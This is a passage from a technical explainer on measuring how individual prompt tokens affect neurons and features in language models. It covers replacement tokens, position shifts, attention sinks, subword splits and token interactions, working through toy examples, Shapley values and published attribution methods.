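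BERT also uses the words after the gap, including the target token. In "Everyone in the office came except", the word "except" makes "Everybody" and "All" likely substitutes, and a unit that responds to exceptions might remain fully active with either. A left-to-right model would not use "except" to choose the substitute, but it would produce words that clash with the rest of the prompt. A single BERT token may also become two tokens in GPT-2, which shifts everything after it. Kim and colleagues avoided this by using BERT's tokenizer for every model they studied.

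The averaging also takes many runs of the studied model, one for each candidate token, and BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens. Kim and colleagues kept only candidates with a probability above 0.00001, which left 791 on average and barely changed the scores (a correlation of 0.9999). With a threshold of 0.001, they needed only 33 candidates, and the correlation was 0.993. For a target at the end of a 20-token prompt, 33 candidates per token still require 627 altered runs, compared with 19 for a fixed replacement.

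### Comparing replacements by accuracy

Hase and colleagues compared five replacements. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on film-review sentiment and natural language inference, with ten random seeds for each combination of model and task. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. Because they removed the same tokens with every replacement, they attributed any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered inputs were.

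The mask token and blocking attention were the two best methods. The largest lead of the better one over the third-best method ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and task. A zero embedding was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on film reviews. Averaging over BERT's substitutes, the method meant to keep inputs natural, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

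That last result is weaker evidence against natural substitutes than it appears. With 80 percent of a review missing, a language model has to invent most of the text, and it may produce ordinary English with the opposite sentiment, which would lower accuracy even though the text reads naturally. Kim and colleagues had warned that BERT's substitutes get worse when too many words are missing, and they replaced at most 20 percent in their own tests. Occluding one token at a time changes the text much less than any of these tests did.

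Kim and colleagues left out the mask token, reasoning that it would obviously cause the out-of-distribution problem because a classifier never sees it during fine-tuning. The classifiers of Hase and colleagues had not seen it during fine-tuning either, yet they handled it better than most alternatives, probably because BERT and RoBERTa had learned to handle it in pretraining. GPT-2 and Llama were not pretrained with a mask token, so this result gives no reason to add one to them.

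Hase and colleagues prefer to train the classifier on altered inputs as well. They doubled each batch of training examples by adding copies with most of the tokens removed. This improved accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between replacements, but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average. The method suits someone building a classifier they want to explain later, but someone studying a neuron in GPT-2 can't use it because further training would change the neuron.

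### The constant that does the least damage

Another approach is to choose a fixed replacement carefully. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, do this mainly for a model's internal components, such as attention heads. They distinguish two effects of replacing a value. Deletion removes information that later computation needed, and only this effect measures the importance of what was removed. Spoofing inserts false information, which either makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state that never occurred in training.

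To keep spoofing small, they search for the constant c that changes the model's output least on average over a set of inputs X:

c* = argmin E[ L( M(X with c), M(X) ) ],

where M(X) is the model's normal output and L measures the difference between two outputs. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage. A random replacement does the average of the damage that its possible values would do as constants, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum.

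Li and Janson measured how much replacing a component of GPT-2 Small damaged the model's predictions on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero, 33 percent as much as the component's mean, and 18 percent as much as its value on another random prompt. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement.

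A trained constant can also replace token embeddings. One experiment in GPT-2 XL replaced the embeddings of a sentence's subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", with a trained constant to find out which components recall facts about it. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6 percent to 8.7 percent, compared with 12.3 percent when random noise was added to the embeddings instead. The noise did less damage because it left part of the original embedding intact.

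The distinction between deletion and spoofing applies to single tokens as well as to internal components. In both cases, the replacement should carry no information about the input. BERT's substitutes fail this requirement because BERT chooses them from the surrounding words, which often reveal the missing word. Changing an internal component to nearly any other value puts the model in an abnormal state, because the components' values largely determine one another. This concern doesn't carry over to tokens, because natural alternatives are easy to find.

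The least damaging constant for a single unit also depends on the prompts used to choose it. Suppose all the prompts begin with "Everyone" and the unit's activation is always 4.0. The embedding that changes the activation least at that position is the embedding of "Everyone", which gives an occlusion score of zero. The set must therefore include prompts with other words in that position. If the activation is 4.0 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, the constant with the smallest average squared error gives an activation of 2.0 on every prompt, provided some embedding can produce that value, and "Everyone" scores 2.0. Alternatively, an investigator can choose the constant by its effect on the model's output, as Li and Janson do, and use it for every unit.

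### Blocking attention to the token

The last option leaves the text unchanged and stops other positions from attending to the token. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls this attention knockout. The method sets the attention score between two chosen positions to minus infinity in every head of the chosen layers, so the softmax that turns scores into weights gives that pair a weight of zero.

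When an attention head is blocked from attending to a token, its other weights grow so that they still sum to 1. If a head at "except" gives 0.5 to "Everyone", 0.3 to "came" and 0.2 to "except" itself, blocking "Everyone" doubles the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) adds controls for this kind of side effect by blocking other connections in the same layers.

Which connections to block depends on the question. Geva and colleagues blocked only the last position from reading the subject of a sentence, in windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in the larger GPT-J. The probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60 percent when the window was in the middle-to-upper layers. This locates the layers where information about the subject reaches the last position, but it doesn't measure the subject's total effect, since other positions could still read the subject and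 pass the information on. *Back to the Question* (2026) separates the two cases by blocking a set of tokens either from the position where the answer appears or from every position outside the set.

To compute an occlusion score, the investigator would block every later position from attending to the token, in every layer up to the unit's. The token's vector then affects no other position, so the result is the same as deleting the token while keeping the other tokens at their original positions. This method needs no special symbol, so it works on GPT-2 and Llama. But it leaves the same words as deletion does, so a remainder like "in the office came except" is still ungrammatical.

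### Natural or fixed

The argument for natural substitutes is that they keep the model in the conditions it was trained for, so a change in activation reflects something it does with real text. They also show which other words activate the unit just as well. But they require many more runs and a second model, whose errors and biases affect the scores. Sampling the words also adds some randomness. The scores measure a word's effect relative to likely alternatives. If every likely alternative activates the unit, the word's score is close to zero, even though the unit would not activate without a word of that kind.

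Fixed replacements take little compute, and anyone with the same model can repeat them exactly. They also come closer to testing whether the unit's activation depends on having any token in that position. But a padding token is itself an input, so its effect may be very different from that of having no token there.

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from classifier outputs, while Li and Janson's comes from language model outputs. Neither kind shows how often padding gives misleading results for a single neuron or feature. Padding and substitution can also be combined. In *N2G*, Foote and colleagues use padding to find the tokens a neuron depends on, then have BERT propose substitutes for those tokens to find other words that activate it. Testing substitutes only for the tokens that score highly with padding takes less compute, and in the bank example it would show that "river" matters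 as one of several words for water.

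## Position shifts and the length of the context

Deleting a token from the prompt also shifts the position of every token after it. A unit may respond to this shift as well as to the loss of the token, so the token's deletion score can include an effect that would have occurred whichever token was deleted from that place.

### What deletion does to positions

The prompt "Everyone in the office came except" has six tokens. Deleting "office" moves "came" and "except" one position to the left, which brings both one position closer to "Everyone", "in" and "the".

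| Token | Position before | Position after | Steps back from "except" before | Steps back after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| in | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| the | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| office | 4 | (deleted) | 2 | (deleted) |
| came | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| except | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of deleting a token depends on how the model represents position. GPT-2 uses learned absolute position embeddings, one trained vector for each place in the text, which it adds to the token embeddings before the first layer. After the deletion, "except" gets the vector for position 5 instead of position 6.

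Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Pythia models use rotary position embeddings, which add nothing to the token's vector and act only inside attention. As Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) set out in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, the score that decides how strongly position i attends to position j is, before scaling,

qᵢ R(j − i) kⱼᵀ,

where qᵢ and kⱼ are vectors that the attention head computes from the two positions, and R is a rotation that depends only on the distance between them. Moving the whole text along by one place therefore changes no score, but bringing two tokens closer together does.

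Deleting "office" leaves five tokens and changes the distance in six of their ten pairs, the ones that span the gap. Deleting "Everyone" changes no distances, because no token comes before it, but in GPT-2 it changes the position vectors of all five remaining tokens.

A shift of one place can matter a great deal to an attention head that attends exactly one token back. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe. Deleting the token after an apostrophe puts the next token directly behind it, so the head probably responds at that token when it did not before.

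Replacing a token with exactly one other token avoids these problems because the remaining tokens keep their positions and their distances from one another. This is the main practical advantage of padding tokens and substitute words over deletion.

### Separating the shift from the missing word

An investigator who wants to delete can still measure the shift separately. Most software for running language models accepts the position numbers as an input, so the shortened prompt can keep its original numbers, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. This requires three runs. Suppose they give the following activations at "except":

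| Run | Activation at "except" |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 4.0 |
| "office" deleted, original position numbers | 3.5 |
| "office" deleted, new position numbers | 2.9 |

The ordinary deletion score is 4.0 − 2.9 = 1.1. Losing the word accounts for 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5 of this, and the shift accounts for the other 3.5 − 2.9 = 0.6. The control works for both absolute and rotary embeddings. It is imperfect because models are trained on consecutive position numbers, which makes a gap slightly unusual as input, but a gap of one place is about the smallest disturbance possible.

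Gao and colleagues use a simpler check when they build short descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. They insert a padding token at the start of the text, which moves every word one place to the right without changing the order of the words or the distances between them. If the feature's activation changes, they treat the feature as dependent on absolute position.

Some features clearly depend on position. In autoencoders trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the two features active on the most tokens always track position. One grows stronger later in the text, and the other grows stronger towards the beginning, except at the first position. Deleting any earlier token moves the target to the left, so it should lower the first feature's activation and raise the second's, whatever the token means. Every earlier token would then get a small positive score for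 the first feature and a small negative score for the second.

The check has two weaknesses. In a rotary model, an extra token at the start doesn't change the distances between the original tokens, so the check can't detect a dependence on those distances. In any model, the extra token also becomes the first token of the text, which can have effects of its own.

### Tokens after the target

In a causal model, a mask stops each position from attending to later ones. The mask applies in every layer, so information can't pass from a later position to an earlier one, even through several attention steps. A token after the target therefore has an occlusion score of zero, apart from rounding error.

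Later tokens can therefore be used to test the code. If one of them has a clearly nonzero score, the program is probably reading the wrong position. This mistake is easy to make with deletion, because the target moves one place left when an earlier token is deleted but doesn't move when a later one is.

BERT and DistilBERT are bidirectional. They have no causal mask, so each position attends to the words on both sides. In "the bank of the river", a unit in BERT can respond at "bank" to "river", but a unit in GPT-2 cannot, so an investigator who wants to know how "river" affects the GPT-2 unit has to choose a target after "river". For a bidirectional model, the occlusion loop has to cover every token in the prompt, including those after the target.

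### Why the first token is a special case

In the worked example, "Everyone" had by far the highest occlusion score, 3.2. It was also the first token, which in many language models serves a function largely unrelated to its meaning.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that models send a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, even when those tokens are irrelevant. They called these tokens attention sinks. They argue that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still place its weight on some tokens. The first tokens can serve as sinks because every later position can attend to them.

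Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on a long book, keeping only the most recent 1,024 tokens in the model's attention memory. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, was 5,158. It fell to 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, and was 5.60 when they replaced those first four tokens with four line breaks. Keeping some tokens at the start of the text therefore mattered far more than which tokens they were. These figures measure the model's output, but the attention weights behind them feed into every unit above the first few layers.

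Barbero and colleagues measured how much attention Llama 3.1 models pay to the marker placed at the beginning of a text. The marker received at least 0.8 of the attention on average in 46 percent of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78 percent in the 405-billion-parameter model. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to one token and that token becomes unavailable, the head's other weights grow fivefold. This can change the activation of a unit that receives the head's output, even if the unit has no connection with the missing token's meaning.

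Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the first token's residual stream vector also has very large values in a few coordinates, about 2,000 in Llama-2-7B compared with a median of 0.2. Setting four of these values to zero destroyed the model's predictions, but setting them to their average left the predictions almost unchanged, so the values work like constants.

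Which tokens have massive values depends on the model. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, only the first token does. In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop or line break does too, and in Mistral-7B, so do some commas and words such as "and" and "of". Occluding a full stop may therefore disturb units that have nothing to do with punctuation.

Units in the lowest layers are less exposed to this effect. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token starts low and jumps around layer 2, along with the length of that token's vector. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, the first position's vector is more than ten times as long as the others, except in the early layers and the last one.

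### What happens when the first token goes

Deleting the first token and rerunning the model usually harms its predictions less than in the failed run where Xiao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 5,158. In that run, the model had processed the remaining tokens while the first ones were still present, so no other token had taken over as the sink. When they recomputed everything from the recent tokens alone, the model predicted the text well.

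In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how another token takes over as the sink. With causal attention, the first token can attend only to itself, so attention never mixes information from other tokens into its vector. They forced the 16th token of a text to attend only to itself as well. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of heads in which that token became a sink rose from 0.1 percent to 74 percent. The effect appeared in all five rotary models they tested, though only weakly in Mistral-7B. Giving the first token a different rotary position number barely weakened the sink. When Gu and colleagues ran models on a single token repeated many times, the first position was a sink in 62 percent of heads in GPT2-XL, which has learned position vectors, but in none of the heads in the Mistral and Llama models they tested. In a rotary model, all the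 copies have identical vectors, so none stands out, but GPT2-XL's position vectors make the first copy different from the rest.

So if an investigator deletes "Everyone", the word "in" will probably become the sink. Gu and colleagues point out that normalisation preserves the massive coordinates and shrinks all the others, which leaves less information about the word itself available to later positions. Deleting "Everyone" may therefore partly remove the effect of "in" as well.

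Some models can't use another token as the attention sink when the beginning-of-text marker is removed. Barbero and colleagues tested this in small models trained in different ways. In a model trained with the marker always in first place, removing it cut the share of heads with a sink from 91 percent to 0.05 percent and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as the sink, and its loss was the same with or without the marker.

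The marker also affects the scores of other words. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how the model's vectors changed at every position. The change spread much further when the marker was absent. They measured whole vectors, not single units, but occlusion scores are likely to be larger without the marker for the same reason. An investigator shouldn't compare scores computed with the marker to scores computed without it.

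Researchers disagree about whether a sink carries any information. Gu and colleagues describe it as a store for surplus attention that contributes little to what a head passes on, and Barbero and colleagues found that the marker contributed the least of any token in one head. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent arguments that the sink also encodes global information that shapes the output. If so, removing a sink deletes information as well as redistributing attention.

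The simplest precaution is to put the model's usual beginning-of-text marker before every prompt, keep it in every run and leave it unscored. "Everyone" is then the second token, and its score depends much less on the sink. If the model has no such marker, replacing "Everyone" with several other words is better than deleting it, because the first position stays filled. In GPT2-XL, Gu and colleagues found a sink in 77 percent of heads on natural text and still in 70 percent on random tokens.

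Padding the start of the prompt with several identical tokens is a poor choice. Kiya and colleagues found that when a prompt opens with a repeated token in Llama-3.2-3B, every copy acquires massive values. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the long vectors of first tokens and repeated tokens to the same small set of neurons. If the unit under study is one of those neurons, it responds to a token being first or repeated, so no word in the prompt explains its activation.

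### Words made of several tokens

Tokenizers split rare words into pieces, and deleting one piece often leaves a different word. If a tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", deleting "un" leaves "happy". The score for "un" then measures the effect of replacing a word with its opposite rather than the effect of removing the word from the sentence.

Deleting the first token of a word can also join the rest of the word to the word before it, because GPT-2's tokenizer attaches the space before a word to the word's first token. If "Gekkonidae" consists of "Gekkon" and "idae", deleting the first piece from "the family Gekkonidae" produces "the familyidae". The investigator should edit the list of tokens rather than the text, since a tokenizer may split "familyidae" differently and change several tokens at once.

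One remedy is to remove or replace all the pieces of a word together. When replacing them, using one replacement token per piece keeps the other tokens in position. This gives the word a single score, which need not equal the sum of the scores for its pieces. But scores for single pieces can be informative. Foote and colleagues found a neuron that responds to the Dutch phrase "de betrokken", and only some of the pieces of "betrokken" were important enough to be included in the neuron's graph. For the neuron that depends on "idae", a single score for "Gekkonidae" would not show the role of the ending.

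### Cutting the context from the left

Foote and colleagues use top activating examples of 1,024 tokens each, most of them irrelevant to the neuron, so they shorten each example before scoring single tokens. They start with the target token alone, add the preceding tokens one at a time, and measure the neuron's activation on the target after each addition. They stop when the activation reaches half its value on the full text. Gao and colleagues use the same threshold for features.

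With the invented unit from the worked example, the readings might be as follows.

| Text | Activation at "except" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| except | 0.2 | |
| came except | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| office came except | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| the office came except | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| in the office came except | 1.0 | 0 |
| Everyone in the office came except | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The activation passes the halfway mark of 2.0 only when "Everyone" appears, so the procedure keeps the whole prompt, including "in" and "the". Truncation shows how far back the unit's context reaches, but occlusion is still needed to show which words within it matter.

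The changes add up to 3.8, the difference between the first and last activations, whereas occlusion scores need not add up to any particular value. But each change measures a token's effect when everything to its left is missing. "Came" adds 0.7 here, but its occlusion score was 1.0 with the full context present.

Truncation also moves the target much further than a single deletion does. In a model with learned absolute positions, a target at position 900 moves to position 10 if only nine earlier tokens remain. In a rotary model, the distances between the remaining tokens stay the same. In both kinds of model, each truncation length puts a different token first, and in the shortest text that token is the target itself. The target's vector may then have the massive values of an attention sink, which can make a unit look inactive even if it needs no context. Keeping a beginning-of-text marker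 in front at every length prevents this, and keeping the original position numbers shows how much of a drop in activation comes from the change in position.

Foote and colleagues call the resulting curve an activation trajectory. They averaged the trajectories of 100 neurons from each layer of a six-layer model. A short stretch of text restored most of the activation in the early layers, but the curves rose more gradually in the later layers, where neurons needed a much longer context on average. This result concerns neurons directly, but it comes from one small model.

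A typical neuron's activation jumps at particular tokens and stays fairly level between them. Averaged over 100 neurons, the curve is smooth because the jumps come at different distances from the target. The neuron that responds to "idae" depends first on the five tokens of "category: reptiles" just before the target. Further back, its activation jumps at "idae", whose distance from the target varies from text to text. A fixed window of 20 tokens, for example, would therefore include "idae" in only some of the texts.

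## Tokens that work together or duplicate one another

Occlusion removes one token at a time, so its scores can mislead when the effects of tokens depend on one another. If a unit activates only when two tokens are both present, removing either one eliminates the activation, and each gets credit for all of it. If two tokens carry the same information, removing one leaves the other to keep the unit active, and both look irrelevant.

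### Two toy units

Consider two imaginary units and a prompt that contains two tokens of interest, A and B. The AND unit has an activation of 1 when both tokens are present and 0 otherwise. The OR unit has an activation of 1 when at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise.

| Tokens present | AND unit | OR unit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

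Removing A lowers the AND unit from 1 to 0, and so does removing B. Each token has an occlusion score of 1, and the scores sum to 2, twice the activation. For the OR unit, neither removal changes anything, so both scores are 0, even though removing both tokens silences the unit. (A gradient can miss these tokens too, because the unit is already at its maximum.)

A ReLU feature behaves like the AND unit if each token adds 1 to its input and its bias is −1. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for a classifier's output. The review "Her acting never fails to impress" is positive because of "never" and "fails" together, and hiding "never" turns the score negative. The OR pattern is likely wherever a text repeats itself. A feature for legal writing may stay on when "judge" is hidden because "court" and "verdict" remain.

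The Bau Lab's course page warns that linear attribution methods underestimate tokens that matter only together. Removing one token at a time from a full prompt instead overestimates these tokens and underestimates duplicates. For the AND unit, the tokens' scores add up to more than their combined effect.

### Two copies of a word under attention

Attention produces a milder form of the OR pattern when a word occurs twice. Suppose an attention head at the target position gives a weight of 0.4 to each copy and a total of 0.2 to everything else, and reads a value of 1 from each copy and 0 from the rest. Its output is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

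If the investigator deletes one copy, the surviving copy's weight rises to 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 because the remaining weights must still sum to 1. The head's output falls from 0.8 to 0.67, a drop of only about 17 percent, even though the deleted copy supplied half of the original output. Deleting both copies lowers the output to 0.

The drop is larger if the replacement also receives attention. If a padding token with a value of 0 replaces one copy and receives as much attention as the rest of the text combined, the weights become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the output falls to 0.5.

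Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove this observation in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. An attention head computes a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. A one-layer transformer without position embeddings therefore gives the same output for a single token as for that token repeated ten times. In an additive model, where each token contributes a fixed amount, the output would change with every copy. So the transformer can't be additive, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

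The proof is about a classifier's output, but it applies to any function of the target token's embedding and the attention output. The activation of a neuron in the first MLP block is such a function, so it can't be a plain sum of token contributions either. Leemann and colleagues left out position embeddings to make the proof tractable, and report that practical models with position embeddings show the same mismatch.

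Leemann and colleagues' alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two scores. The value is the token's effect by itself, and the importance is its weight when other tokens are present. In the example above, each copy would have a value of 1 and the other tokens a value of 0, while the importances would determine the attention weights. They developed SLALOM for classifier outputs, not for single units.

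### Needed or enough

Removing a single token tests whether it is necessary when the rest of the prompt is present, but not whether it is sufficient to activate the unit without the other tokens. In the prompt "Everyone in the office came except", the relative drop of 0.80 for "Everyone" means that the unit is mostly off without that word. To test whether "Everyone" is sufficient, the investigator has to remove "in the office came" and keep "Everyone".

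This reverse experiment keeps the target and one context token, removes the rest of the context, and compares the activation with the target's activation alone. Keeping A changes the AND unit's activation by 0 − 0 = 0 and the OR unit's by 1 − 0 = 1. So A is necessary but not sufficient to activate the AND unit, and sufficient but not necessary to activate the OR unit.

For a prompt with 20 context tokens, the reverse experiment takes 20 runs plus one for the target alone, about as many as single removals. Its weakness is that the prompts are much less like normal text. With 19 of the 20 context tokens missing, a unit may stay off for that reason rather than because the remaining token is insufficient.

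### Removing spans

Removing several consecutive tokens at once is the way to detect neighbouring duplicates that requires the least computation. A window of three tokens has 18 possible positions in a context of 20, so testing them all takes slightly fewer runs than removing each token individually. If A and B are next to each other, a window that covers both lowers the OR unit's activation from 1 to 0.

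The window's score doesn't show which of its tokens mattered, or whether one of them would have been enough. The window also misses copies further apart than its width, because it never removes them together. An investigator who suspects repetition can remove every copy of a word in a single run, but this leaves synonyms in place.

For long prompts, the investigator can remove whole paragraphs first and then test smaller pieces only in the paragraphs that scored highly. *AttriBoT* (2024) evaluates this kind of hierarchical attribution as a way to approximate leave-one-out scores for a model's response. The method saves computation but can miss a fact that appears in two paragraphs, because each paragraph may score close to zero and so not be tested further.

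Researchers have removed parts of the input to study internal units as well as outputs. For example, Zhou and colleagues experimented with patches of images, and Foote and colleagues truncated text.

### Removing pairs

To measure how two tokens combine, the investigator removes each one separately and then both together. The interaction score is

I(i, j) = a(x) − a(x without i) − a(x without j) + a(x without both),

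where a is the unit's activation at the target. It equals the sum of the two single occlusion scores minus the score for removing both. If the tokens contribute independently, the result is zero.

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the AND unit and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR unit. A positive interaction means the tokens' joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one usually means they duplicate each other. For the head's output, the interaction between the two copies under attention is 0.8 − 0.67 − 0.67 + 0 = −0.53.

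The interaction score can also be negative when two tokens suppress a unit only if they occur together. Suppose the activation is 1 with both tokens present and 3 in the other three cases. The interaction is 1 − 3 − 3 + 3 = −2, but the tokens aren't duplicates. The single-token scores distinguish this case from duplication. Both are −2 here, since removing either token raises the activation, whereas for duplicates they are zero or positive.

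The interaction also depends on whether the unit is measured before or after its activation function. In the ReLU version of the AND unit, the pre-activation is 1 with both tokens, 0 with one and −1 with neither, so its interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0. The tokens contribute independently to the unit's input, and the interaction of +1 after the ReLU comes entirely from the threshold.

Testing tokens in pairs can still miss a word's effect. If a prompt contains three copies of a word and any one of them is enough to activate the unit, removing one or two copies leaves the activation at 1, so every single-token score and every pairwise interaction is 0. The activation drops only when all three copies are removed. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) uses a version of the formula for groups of any size, which adds and subtracts the results for all subsets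 of the group.

Removing every pair of 20 context tokens takes 190 runs, plus 20 for the single removals and one for the original prompt, for a total of 211. With 1,000 context tokens, there are 499,500 pairs, so the investigator has to shorten the prompt first or test only tokens that seem related.

Published work on pairs mostly measures effects on the model's output. For instance, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) measures interactions between neighbouring context tokens when a model predicts the next one. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) removes internal features instead of tokens, but still measures the model's behaviour. It removes random subsets of the 16 most active features at one position and measures a behaviour such as subject–verb agreement.

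Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, adding the effects of single features ranked new subsets of features with an average correlation of 0.978 to their true order. Including pairs raised this to 0.996. Features therefore interacted in every combination, but their single effects already predicted most of the result. This gives some support to additive descriptions of how features affect the output. However, no tokens were removed, so the results don't show how tokens combine to activate a feature.

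### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. For tokens, imagine starting with every context token removed and restoring them one at a time in random order. A token's Shapley value is its average effect on the activation at the moment when it returns. For n context tokens,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ a(S with i) − a(S) ],

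where the sum runs over every set S of the other tokens, |S| is the number of tokens in the set, and a(S) is the activation when only those context tokens are present.

For each toy unit, A and B can return in two orders. In the AND unit, A adds 0 when it returns first and 1 when it returns second, which averages one half. In the OR unit, A adds 1 when it returns first and 0 when it returns second, which also averages one half. B has the same value by symmetry.

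According to *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), these values are attractive because they sum to the difference between the full result and the result with every token removed, and because a token that never contributes gets zero. In both toy examples, the two values of one half sum to the activation of 1, whereas the occlusion scores sum to 2 in one and 0 in the other.

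Shapley values do not distinguish a unit that requires both tokens (AND) from one that either token can activate (OR). With two tokens, each token's Shapley value is the average of its necessity and sufficiency scores. These scores are 1 and 0 for the AND unit and 0 and 1 for the OR unit, so the Shapley value is 0.5 in both cases. An investigator who needs to know whether a unit requires both tokens should report the two scores separately or report the interaction alongside the Shapley values.

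The ordinary occlusion score is the term in a token's Shapley value in which all the other tokens are present. Its weight is 1/n, so it has less influence as the number of context tokens grows, and with 20 tokens its weight is only 5 percent. Most of the other terms compare prompts with many tokens missing, so unfamiliar inputs are a bigger concern. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) treats the removal method and the formula as separate choices, so one can compute Shapley values with plausible substitutes instead of padding, though this takes more computation.

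Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every subset of the context, which for 20 tokens means 1,048,576 runs. Sampling subsets reduces the number of runs but adds random error. *TokenSHAP* (2024) samples subsets of a prompt's tokens and scores each subset by how closely the model's response resembles its response to the full prompt. This measures the model's output, whereas *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) computes Shapley values for a single neuron. It assigns those values to the neuron's direct inputs, though, which in a language model are coordinates of a vector that already mixes information from many tokens.

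### Fitting a linear model to random removals

Another approach removes many tokens at random in each run and fits a simple equation to the results. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses it to find the parts of a prompt, usually sentences, that led a model to a particular statement. Each run keeps each sentence with a probability of one half and records the log odds of the original statement. *ContextCite* then fits a linear model with one weight per sentence, which is that sentence's attribution score. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero.

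Assuming that only a few sentences matter makes most of the runs unnecessary. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough for a good fit, whereas removing each sentence separately would take 98. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. Across three datasets and two models, scores from 32 runs predicted the effects of removals at least as well as leave-one-out scores did.

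A linear model can't represent either toy unit. Leaving aside LASSO's penalty, which shrinks the weights, the best fits over the four combinations of tokens are

AND: −¼ + ½A + ½B  and  OR: ¼ + ½A + ½B,

where A and B are 1 when the token is present and 0 when it is absent. The weights are one half each, like the Shapley values, and only the constant differs. With both tokens present, the first equation predicts 0.75 and the second 1.25, though the activation is 1 in both cases. Every other prediction is off by 0.25 too.

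Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many parts of a prompt contain the same information, because the response changes only when all of them are removed. They recommend holding out a few runs to check the fit. Ma and colleagues' measure of additivity expresses the error as the share of the variation that the best linear model leaves unexplained. This share is one third for both toy examples. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, where the parts removed were features, the median was about 2 percent.

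ContextCite also fit less well when the parts were single words instead of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on a larger number of words than of sentences, or that words may depend on one another more strongly than sentences do. Either would be a problem for token attribution. They suspect that word-level scores need more runs.

ContextCite measures outputs, but it needs only one number per run, which could be a unit's activation. The removal rate would probably have to change. If a feature needs three particular tokens and each is kept with probability 0.5, all three are present in only one run in eight, or about four of 32 runs, and the activation would be zero in most of the others. Keeping each token with probability 0.9 leaves all three present in 73 percent of runs, but each token is then missing from only about three of the 32.

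In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) avoid fitting a new linear model for every prompt. They use removals on a set of training examples to learn how much weight to give each attention head, then score the tokens in new prompts from the attention weights alone. This method, too, predicts effects on generated text, and it still gives each token a single additive score.

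### Searching for larger interactions

A 100-token prompt contains more than 75 million groups of five tokens. SPEX avoids testing every group by assuming that only a few matter. It writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of tokens. Each term's sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's tokens are present. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, like those used to recover damaged messages, to choose which tokens to hide in each run. It then identifies the important groups from the pattern of changes across runs.

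Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to inputs with up to about 1,000 parts. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators marked as necessary for the answer. In a photograph of a dog with a basketball, the dog and the ball had a positive interaction, as in the AND unit, and different parts of the dog had negative interactions, as in the OR unit.

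For 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number roughly tenfold by using the fact that important groups tend to contain smaller important groups. When one member was dropped from an important group, the remaining group was also important in more than 80 percent of cases on average. Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX fits a series of small trees to the results of random removals, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. It then extracts the interactions from the trees.

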